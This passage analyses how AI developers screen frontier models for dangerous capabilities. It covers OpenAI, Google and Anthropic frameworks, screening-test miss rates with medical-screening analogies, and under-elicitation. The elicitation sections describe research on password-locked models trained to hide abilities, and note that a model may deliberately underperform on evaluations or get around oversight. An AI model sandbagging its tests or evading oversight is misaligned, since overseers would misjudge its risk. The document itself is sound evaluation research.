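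For each model the framework covers, the process runs as follows.

1. OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests of abilities that approximate the dangerous one. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance to show that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
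3. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather more evidence. A deep dive may involve expert red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.
4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI tries to make the first stage more demanding than an ordinary benchmark run by testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Even so, it treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

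If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may clear the model without a deep dive. OpenAI says it will carry out periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests are accurate. These checks matter because a company that runs deep dives only on models its automated tests have flagged will discover false alarms but not misses. The framework doesn't specify how often the checks will take place or how OpenAI will choose the models.

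In an earlier step, OpenAI decides which models are covered. Every frontier model it plans to release is, but an incremental update or a distilled model is covered only if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. To know about such an increase, OpenAI has to do some testing or hear from users.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach to bring together its safeguards in training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework's levels in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes its safeguards from research to release. No new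 version of the framework itself appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the two-stage procedure of April 2025 still seems to be in force.

### Google's alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, is built around Critical Capability Levels, the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk if Google took no precautions. Google assesses every new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The main tests are "early warning evaluations", which show how close a model is to each level.

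Google gives later versions of the same model a lighter check. It looks at the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks to see whether its capabilities have materially increased. It may also run a light version of the early warning evaluations. Google does another full assessment only if capabilities have materially increased and the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may use the same check on models behind the frontier.

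For each Critical Capability Level, Google sets an alert threshold. This is meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment, so the margin has to cover the progress likely to happen in between. Google doesn't publish a formula, but a simple version would be

A = T − r × m

where A is the alert threshold, T is the test score expected at the dangerous level, r is the expected gain per month, and m is the number of months until the next assessment. If T is 70, progress is 2 points a month and assessments are six months apart, the alert threshold should be 58. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, it should fall to 46. Google says it may run tests more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. It would need a further margin if its tests understated what the model could do.

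When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by changing what triggers the next one. An outsider would need to see the follow-up evidence to judge whether the change was justified.

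The April 2026 version of Google's framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe risks. Google has defined one for CBRN weapons, which applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. It has defined another for models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight, but none for cyberattacks.

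A Tracked Capability Level and an alert threshold both come before a Critical Capability Level, but an alert threshold is a warning sign, while a Tracked Capability Level describes an actual danger and has its own requirements. Before releasing a model at a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The extra tier makes some testing mistakes less serious. If testing wrongly places a model just below the critical level for CBRN weapons, the model may still get the safeguards for the tracked level.

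### Tracking precursor capabilities

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks, propose using more than one warning point. They suggest breaking each dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities" and sorting these into zones by how close they are to the dangerous one. Developers would report a precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as their internal tests found it, before releasing the model.

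For cyberattacks, the steps might be, in sequence, explaining a known software flaw, exploiting a flaw the tester has pointed out, finding an unknown flaw, and breaking into a defended network without help. A developer that tracked all four could see a model moving toward the last one and prepare a more demanding test in time. With only one pass mark, the developer may get no warning until a model exceeds it.

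This only works if models gain the abilities in roughly the expected order. A model might learn to exploit flaws by practicing on programming tasks but explain them badly, or it might gain two abilities in one training run. The zones are therefore more useful for deciding when to test more thoroughly than for showing that a model is safe. The absence of a precursor can show that a model is safe only if the final capability requires that precursor.

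### How much testing is proportionate

A February 2026 paper in *Science* by Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, describes how a regulator might apply the EU's principle of proportionality when choosing between cheap and expensive tests. The principle requires a test to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

A suitable test has to reach a minimum level of effectiveness, meaning how much it reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose judging effectiveness by four qualities: the test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences in performance, relate closely to the risk, and follow sound measurement practice. These are matters of degree, so a regulator would decide case by case how much of each is enough.

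Suppose that test A costs 1 unit and has an effectiveness of 30, test B costs 4 and has 60, and test C costs 5 and has 55. A regulator shouldn't demand C, because B is more effective and costs less. Both A and B count as necessary, since neither is better on both cost and effectiveness. The regulator then has to balance them by asking whether B's extra information is worth four times the cost.

Real tests are much harder to rank, because one may be more realistic while another covers more cases. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a settled way to put such qualities on one scale, and that the final choice requires a value judgement.

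One example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The paper compares three tests for this threat. The cheapest is HonestCyberEval, which it calls a screening evaluation. Testers plant flaws in the code and point the model to the parts that contain them. A real attacker wouldn't get this help, so a model that fails is unlikely to succeed in practice, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals and covers more steps of an attack, but is harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but appears to be the most expensive.

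Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a test like HonestCyberEval and moving to the other two if the results are inconclusive, indicate a higher risk, or are too high to distinguish between models. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk. For an untested model, they suggest choosing the first test based on facts such as its training data, how the developer built it, and how many people may use it.

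The early tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so failing one is stronger evidence that a model can't do the real task, and the regulator doesn't need to run a realistic simulation for every weak model. But a model could still fail an easy test for an unrelated reason, such as badly designed tools, and the regulator would then have no reason to move on to the next test. Skipping those simulations is therefore worthwhile only if such failures are rare.

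### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. Screening tests can become saturated quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. A limit of 50% would have cleared the first model and flagged the second. If all later models also score above the limit, they will all need in-depth evaluation, and the screening test will no longer save any work.

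For example, Anthropic needed to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its system card for the model, released in February 2026, reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling it out. One test measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. With an experimental setup, Opus 4.6 sped the code up 427-fold, well above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

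Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought three months of improvements to the model's tools could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The survey had an advantage over a benchmark because the employees could judge the model on real work. But a survey of 16 people at the company that wants to release the model is weak evidence that it falls below the threshold, and outsiders can't easily repeat it.

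Google's framework allows similar evidence for AI research. Google may look at how much its own models are speeding up its work, on the assumption that no outside group will put much more effort into using them for this purpose. A company can't observe its own staff making biological weapons, so for that risk it has to build harder tests or pay for human trials.

Cybersecurity tests have reached the same ceiling. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's earlier model Sol scored 78.5%. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test or establish that the model is safe. OpenAI ran further evaluations before concluding in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

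Saturation mainly causes false alarms, and therefore extra testing, when the limit is fixed, but it can cause misses when the assessment is relative. If a reference model and a much more capable new model both score 99%, the comparison shows no increase in danger. A developer should therefore stop using a benchmark for such comparisons well before the reference model gets near the top score.

### Contamination and specialized models

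Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. Its score then reflects memory as well as ability. Under a fixed limit, a weak model with an inflated score gets an unnecessary in-depth evaluation. Relative assessment is again more vulnerable, because the reference model may be the contaminated one. Suppose a reference model would score 60 on ability alone but scores 72 because it has memorized some of the answers. An uncontaminated new model that scores 68 will appear less capable than the reference, although it is more capable. New questions, or newly planted flaws like those in HonestCyberEval, avoid contamination as long as they stay out of training data.

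A specialized model poses the opposite problem, because it can score poorly on a general benchmark yet be very capable in one dangerous field. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences and can't answer ordinary exam questions in English. It would look harmless on a test of general knowledge, and a regulator would learn nothing from the score about what it can do with DNA. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

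METR's template requires in-depth evaluation of any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, whatever its scores on screening benchmarks. A developer can use its training records to apply this rule before it measures any dangerous ability. METR adds that biological design tools may need further tests and safeguards that the template doesn't cover. The template has no similar rule for models specially trained to hack, so a developer would have to rely on the cybersecurity benchmarks to identify one that was otherwise weak.

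## How often two-stage testing misses a dangerous model

If a screening evaluation wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer never runs the in-depth evaluation that could have corrected the mistake. Doctors face the same problem when they give a cheap test to everyone and an expensive one only to people who test positive. Medical statisticians have worked out how to estimate how many cases this sequence misses.

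Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated Covid-19 testing in 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected. They assumed that a rapid test detects 70% of infections and a laboratory PCR test 90%. Giving everyone the PCR test missed 2,000 infections. They also simulated giving everyone the rapid test, then giving the PCR test only to those who tested positive. This reduced the number of PCR tests to 16,400 but missed 7,400 infections. The rapid test alone would have missed 6,000, because the PCR test wrongly clears some infected people whom the rapid test has flagged. However, the two-test sequence produced 48 false positives, compared with 1,600 for the PCR test alone.

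### The formulas

Let p be the share of models above the capability threshold, S1 the sensitivity of the screen, and S2 the sensitivity of the in-depth evaluation on the models that the screen flags. A developer identifies a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, which happens with probability S1 × S2. The chance that a model is dangerous and testing misses it is therefore

M = p × (1 − S1 × S2)

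The screen also flags some harmless models. If its specificity is Sp, the share of all models it flags is

F = p × S1 + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

If the screen costs c1, the in-depth evaluation costs c2, and a miss causes an average loss of L, the expected cost per model is

E = c1 + F × c2 + M × L

Even if the in-depth evaluation caught every dangerous model it tested (S2 = 100%), M would still be p × (1 − S1) of all models, because the dangerous models that the first test misses never get the second. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, likewise note that when patients are tested in sequence, a first test with poor sensitivity gives the whole sequence poor sensitivity, however good the second test is.

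### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of models are above the threshold. The screen costs $20,000 and has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The in-depth evaluation costs $1 million and has 95% sensitivity, both on flagged models and on models in general.

Of every 100 models, the screen flags nine of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, or 27% in all. Testing costs an average of $20,000 + 0.27 × $1 million = $290,000 per model, which is $710,000 less than giving every model the in-depth evaluation. But misses rise from 0.5% of all models to 1.45%. The developer should use the screen only if the savings exceed the expected loss from the extra misses, which means that a miss must cost less than

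$710,000 / 0.0095 ≈ $75 million

If the screen's sensitivity is only 50%, misses rise to 5.25% and the break-even loss falls to about $16 million.

| | In-depth evaluation for every model | Screen with 90% sensitivity | Screen with 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that get the in-depth evaluation | 100% | 27% | 23% |
| Testing cost per model | $1,000,000 | $290,000 | $250,000 |
| Misses, as a share of all models | 0.5% | 1.45% | 5.25% |
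| Break-even loss per miss | – | about $75 million | about $16 million |

The worse screen saves another $40,000 per model on testing, entirely because it clears dangerous models that the better screen would have sent on to the in-depth evaluation.

The example leaves out the cost of placing a harmless model in the high tier, which counts in favour of screening. Suppose the in-depth evaluation wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and each mistake costs $10 million in unnecessary safeguards and lost business. Testing every model in depth would misplace 4.5% of all models, while screening first would misplace only 0.9%. Screening would therefore save another $360,000 per model and raise the break-even loss to about $113 million.

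The other is that a developer can spend the savings on better testing. With a budget of $1 million per model, the 90% screen would leave about $3.6 million for each in-depth evaluation. If a $1 million evaluation caught only 70% of dangerous models and a $3.6 million one caught 95%, screening would reduce misses from 3% to 1.45% of all models. So a developer with a fixed budget may be right to screen, but only if it puts the savings into the in-depth evaluations.

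### Comparing the break-even loss with severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A low reading of that definition is $200 billion, which is more than 2,600 times the $75 million break-even loss.

Most misses might cause no harm at all, however, so L has to be an average. If H is the size of the harm and q is the extra chance of it that results from putting a dangerous model in the wrong tier, then

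L = q × H

When H is $200 billion, the 90% screen is worth using only if q is below about 1 in 2,700, and the 50% screen only if q is below about 1 in 12,700. OpenAI's governance framework also covers much smaller disasters, in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For a loss of $1 billion, the limits on q are about 1 in 13 for the 90% screen and 1 in 63 for the 50% screen.

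Nobody has a reliable estimate of q. It is small if few people attempt an attack, if most attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model, if the low tier's safeguards would stop them, or if attackers could use another company's equally capable model. It grows with the number of users and the length of time a model stays available. For a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, a chance above 1 in 2,700 over the model's lifetime seems plausible. Claiming a chance above 1 in 13 would take much stronger evidence. The case against screening is therefore strongest for capabilities that could lead to the largest disasters.

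The developer pays for the testing, while the public would bear most of a $200 billion loss. A developer that counted only its own losses would use a much smaller L, so it would choose screening in cases where a regulator would want every model tested in depth. The regulator still has to make the value judgement that Mougan and colleagues leave to it, but the formula shows which quantities it and the developer would have to argue about.

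### How common dangerous models are

The break-even loss also depends heavily on p. If 1% of models were dangerous, the 90% screen would be worth using for any loss below about $814 million per miss. If half of them were, the limit would be about $9 million. When dangerous models are rare, evaluating every model in depth would mostly mean evaluating harmless ones, and the screen has few dangerous ones to miss. In Pokharel and colleagues' second scenario, border screening, 50 of 100,000 people are infected. The two-test sequence needs 3,034 PCR tests and misses about 19 infections, although its sensitivity is the same as before.

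Screening therefore works better for a developer whose models are far behind the frontier than for one whose last few models were close to a threshold. But developers estimate p from earlier test results, so if their screens missed some dangerous models, their estimate will be too low and screening will look safer than it is.

### Choosing the cut-off

A screening evaluation usually produces a score, and the developer decides how high a score must be to justify an in-depth evaluation. Lowering this cut-off flags more dangerous models and more harmless ones.

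Bowel cancer screening shows how large the effect can be. Programmes in many countries measure traces of blood in a stool sample and offer a colonoscopy to people above a cut-off. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT) by cutoffs* compares the cut-offs in use around the world by applying them to a hypothetical 100,000 people, 700 of whom have cancer. The lowest cut-off, 8.5 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, finds 687 cancers but requires 17,598 colonoscopies. The highest, 120 micrograms, requires 2,636 colonoscopies but finds 389 cancers. Moving from the highest cut-off to the lowest takes about 50 extra colonoscopies for each extra cancer found.

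England was using the 120-microgram cut-off when *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening* was published. The paper, based on a pilot study of 27,238 people, estimated that this cut-off found 47.8% of cancers and that a cut-off of 20 micrograms would find 82.2%. The 20-microgram cut-off would have sent 7.8% of participants for further investigation. A health service with too few colonoscopists may have to accept a high cut-off, just as an AI developer may have too few biologists to test every flagged model.

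The earlier example can be extended to three cut-offs on the same screening evaluation, again with invented numbers.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models flagged | Testing cost per model | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 95% | 11.5% | $135,000 | 3.35% |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | 27% | $290,000 | 1.45% |
| Low | 98% | 50% | 54.8% | $568,000 | 0.69% |
| No screen | – | – | 100% | $1,000,000 | 0.5% |

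Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one costs about $8 million per miss avoided. Moving from the middle to the low one costs about $37 million, and abandoning the screen costs about $227 million. If a miss costs $100 million on average, the middle cut-off is worse than testing every model in depth, but the low cut-off is better than either. A developer that finds its screen too risky should therefore consider lowering the cut-off before giving up on screening.

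The first test in a sequence should generally be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes this as the usual order, with a highly specific second test to confirm the positives. The second test can correct a false alarm, but it isn't run on cases the first one missed. A developer that wants to reduce its workload will be tempted to make the first test less sensitive, raising the cut-off until it flags only as many models as its staff can handle.

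### When both tests fail for the same reason

The example assumed that the two tests' errors are independent, so the in-depth evaluation catches 95% of dangerous models whether or not the screen flagged them. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors are related. The assumption is doubtful for AI models because both tests may use the same inadequate tools, for example, or the model may deliberately underperform on both.

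The table shows what would happen to 1,000 dangerous models if the two stages' errors were independent, and what would happen if the screen also missed every model that the in-depth evaluation misses. In both cases, the screen alone would catch 900 models and the in-depth evaluation alone would catch 950.

| Result | Independent errors | Fully overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 855 | 900 |
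| Only the screen flags it | 45 | 0 |
| Only the in-depth evaluation would flag it | 95 | 50 |
| Neither would flag it | 5 | 50 |

Overlap slightly helps the ordinary two-stage sequence, which catches 900 dangerous models instead of 855. The dangerous models that the in-depth evaluation would miss never reach it, so it catches all the ones that do. Pokharel and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where a second test that tends to agree with the first is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative.

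Overlapping errors are a problem when a developer relies on one test to catch what another has missed. When run on all 100 wrongly cleared models, the in-depth evaluation would miss 5 if the two tests' errors were independent, but 50 if they overlapped fully. Full overlap would also make the screen's sensitivity appear to be about 95%, rather than its true 90%, when measured against the 950 models that the in-depth evaluation flags.

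The same problem affects a developer that runs several cheap benchmarks and sends a model on for further testing if any of them flags it. Three benchmarks that each miss 20% of dangerous models would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example about methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

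Fanshawe and colleagues found signs of overlap in real data on repeat bowel tests. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. An independent second test should have raised the combined figure to 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the figure stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are too few to measure the overlap precisely, though the small benefit from repeating the same test is unsurprising.

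A developer can make its tests less likely to miss the same dangerous models, for instance by using different tools and kinds of task in each. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators bring different expertise and methods, which may also help. These evaluators will help less if the developer gives them only the same limited access that weakened its own screen.

### Working without a measured sensitivity

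No developer appears to have published a measured sensitivity for its screening evaluation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with "high recall" (high sensitivity), but only as a goal.

A developer can't calculate the screen's sensitivity from the ordinary results of two-stage testing. Suppose that a screen flags 27 of 100 models and a perfect in-depth evaluation confirms that nine of them are dangerous. The screen's sensitivity would be 90% if it missed one dangerous model and 50% if it missed nine. The developer would have the same records in both cases, because it never tested the other 73 models in depth.

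Bowel screening programmes can partly fill this gap because missed cancers usually cause symptoms eventually. *The optimal cut‐off value in fit‐based colorectal cancer screening* is a Danish study of 531,828 people. Screening detected 2,086 cancers, and another 461 were diagnosed later in people the test had cleared, so the sensitivity was about 82%. An AI developer can't wait for missed models to cause disasters, so it would have to test a random sample of cleared models in depth.

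A developer would also need enough dangerous models to test the screen on. Fanshawe and colleagues found that a single bowel test detected nine of 10 cancers, so its sensitivity was probably between 55.5% and 99.7%. A developer with 10 known dangerous models would face similar uncertainty. In the worked example, a screen with a sensitivity in that range could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

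Sensitivity also varies with how dangerous the missed models are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests that range from mild to severe levels of danger. In the simplest version, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is

D = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far the model is above the threshold and r is the rate at which the tests detect danger per unit of that distance. If r is 0.3, the tests detect 95% of models that are 10 points above the threshold but only 45% of those that are 2 points above it. A developer that tried out its screen on clearly dangerous models would therefore overestimate its sensitivity to borderline ones. Bova and colleagues say that it is challenging to infer detection rates from real evaluations, partly because evaluators combine several sets of tests and because false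 positives, which their model leaves out, also occur.

Even if the screen's sensitivity hasn't been measured, the sequence can catch only the dangerous models that the screen flags. A developer also has reason to assume that the sensitivity is lower than the screen's designers hope, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst-case risk. The possible losses from missing a dangerous model are unlimited, whereas the screen in the worked example can save at most $980,000 per model.

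A developer can also calculate how sensitive its screen must be to be worth using. Suppose a miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, an average loss of $200 million per miss. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, the screen's sensitivity must be above about 96%. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would have to test the screen on about 80 models known to be dangerous, and the screen would have to flag every one.

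## When testers get less out of a model than it can do

Under-elicitation is one reason a screening evaluation can miss a dangerous model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets and the score it could get with thorough elicitation. This gap is usually larger when a screen uses standard prompts, few tools, few attempts and little computing time.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well when someone asks in a particular way. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt. Testers can't try every prompt, which is one reason they can't fully rule out a capability.

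The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists the main techniques for getting more out of a model in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and pick the best. They can run it inside an agent scaffold, a program that lets it act, see the result and continue. They can also have several copies criticise each other's work, or change the model itself by fine-tuning it.

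Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^n

A model with a 5% success rate will probably fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Repeated attempts help most when an attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker often finds out within seconds whether an exploit has succeeded, while a novice trying to grow a virus may wait days and use up materials each time.

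### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements of this kind by converting them into training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with an improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of

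C′ / C

For example, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked one for each problem. Together they beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. On this report's earlier scale, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score, a fivefold gain adds about 7 points and a 20-fold gain about 13. A single improvement could therefore matter more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that required Anthropic to do a comprehensive assessment in 2025.

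These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have reported the benchmarks on which a new technique did best. Gains from different techniques also may not multiply when a tester combines them.

METR (2024) measured the gap on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, research questions and a few cybersecurity exercises. With a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model could choose the best. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

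So most of the improvement came from OpenAI's own training. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It also had reason to think its estimate might be too low, because it lacked full access to the model and left out several obvious techniques. Two public scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so testers can also accidentally lower a score by choosing the wrong scaffold.

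### Recovering hidden abilities

Nobody knows a model's true maximum ability, so it is hard to tell how much of it a technique has failed to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose maximum they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

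Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each had its own password.

Poor examples from a weaker model often left performance far below the known maximum, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had used examples from an earlier Claude when it fine-tuned Claude 3 to test for CBRN and cyber abilities, which weakens the conclusions from those tests. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

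Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), built models whose hidden abilities were harder to unlock. Prompting recovered these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning as the default where testers have the access.

Both experiments used artificially hidden abilities, which may be easier to recover than those that testers overlook in ordinary models. The results suggest that a screen without fine-tuning can miss much of what a model can do, and that fine-tuning becomes less reliable when nobody can supply good examples. Good examples are likely to be unavailable for the most dangerous tasks, because few experts can demonstrate them and a developer may not want to collect the demonstrations.

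### What a larger token budget adds

Recent experiments have focused on token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write while working on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They gave each model five runs per task in which it could submit up to 999 answers without feedback on whether they were correct, and five with that feedback. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model summarised its earlier work and continued. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the one in the experiment.

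| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

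The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it covers only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. Gains in software were small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A screen limited to 1 million tokens would therefore understate software ability considerably, while one with 16 million might understate it very little.

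Feedback also affected scores on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when it wasn't. The higher figure is more relevant to a hacker, who can see whether an attack works, than to someone following advice they can't check.

Larger token budgets have produced large and continuing gains on cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, conducted with the security company Irregular, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about a further 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

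None of the seven benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' paper tests the laboratory skills involved in making a biological weapon. HealthBench is the closest in subject, but giving good medical advice is a poor proxy for helping someone grow a virus. The best recent measurements of the gap therefore provide little evidence about the threat that many capability thresholds focus on.

A tester can at least check whether a budget was too small for a particular model. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the full budget B with the score at half that budget:

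g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log10(2)

Here g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat the score as levelled off when g is below 1. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, g is about 10, so the test stopped too early. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a similar check, which involves counting every unfinished run as a failure at each token amount and looking for a sudden rise in the score near the end. If the score has levelled off, a shortage of tokens isn't holding it down, but better tools or fine-tuning might still raise it.

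### Why the gap matters most near the threshold

A small token budget cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would therefore have failed it in a screening test limited to 2.5 million tokens.

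A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models in its hacking tests, the estimated horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a capability threshold were set at eight hours, these models would fall well below it when tested with 2.5 million tokens and well above it with 50 million.

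In 2025, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a warning sign, and was willing to conclude that a model without this ability hadn't reached its thresholds for automated AI research. AISI's figures show that token budgets can change results on tasks of about that length, but they don't show that Anthropic misjudged a model, because software tasks differ from hacking challenges.

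Testing with more tokens is unlikely to change a model's tier if the model is very weak and soon gets stuck, or if it is strong enough to exceed the threshold with fewer tokens. The extra tokens matter for models in between.

### Anthropic's elicitation standard

A developer can try to close the gap by specifying how hard its testers must work. A 2025 policy required Anthropic to test models without safety training and with a realistic attacker's resources, on the assumption that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal it. Anthropic could place a model below a capability threshold only if its researchers failed to get sufficiently useful results from it under these conditions. At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

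The standard also left a margin for later improvements. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately well-resourced group. The margin covered customers who might modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products and thieves who might improve a stolen copy. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next comprehensive assessment, though it admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

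All of this applied only to the comprehensive assessment. The preliminary assessment had no minimum standard for elicitation, so poor results on it could exempt a model from the elicitation standard, at least until the six-month rule applied.

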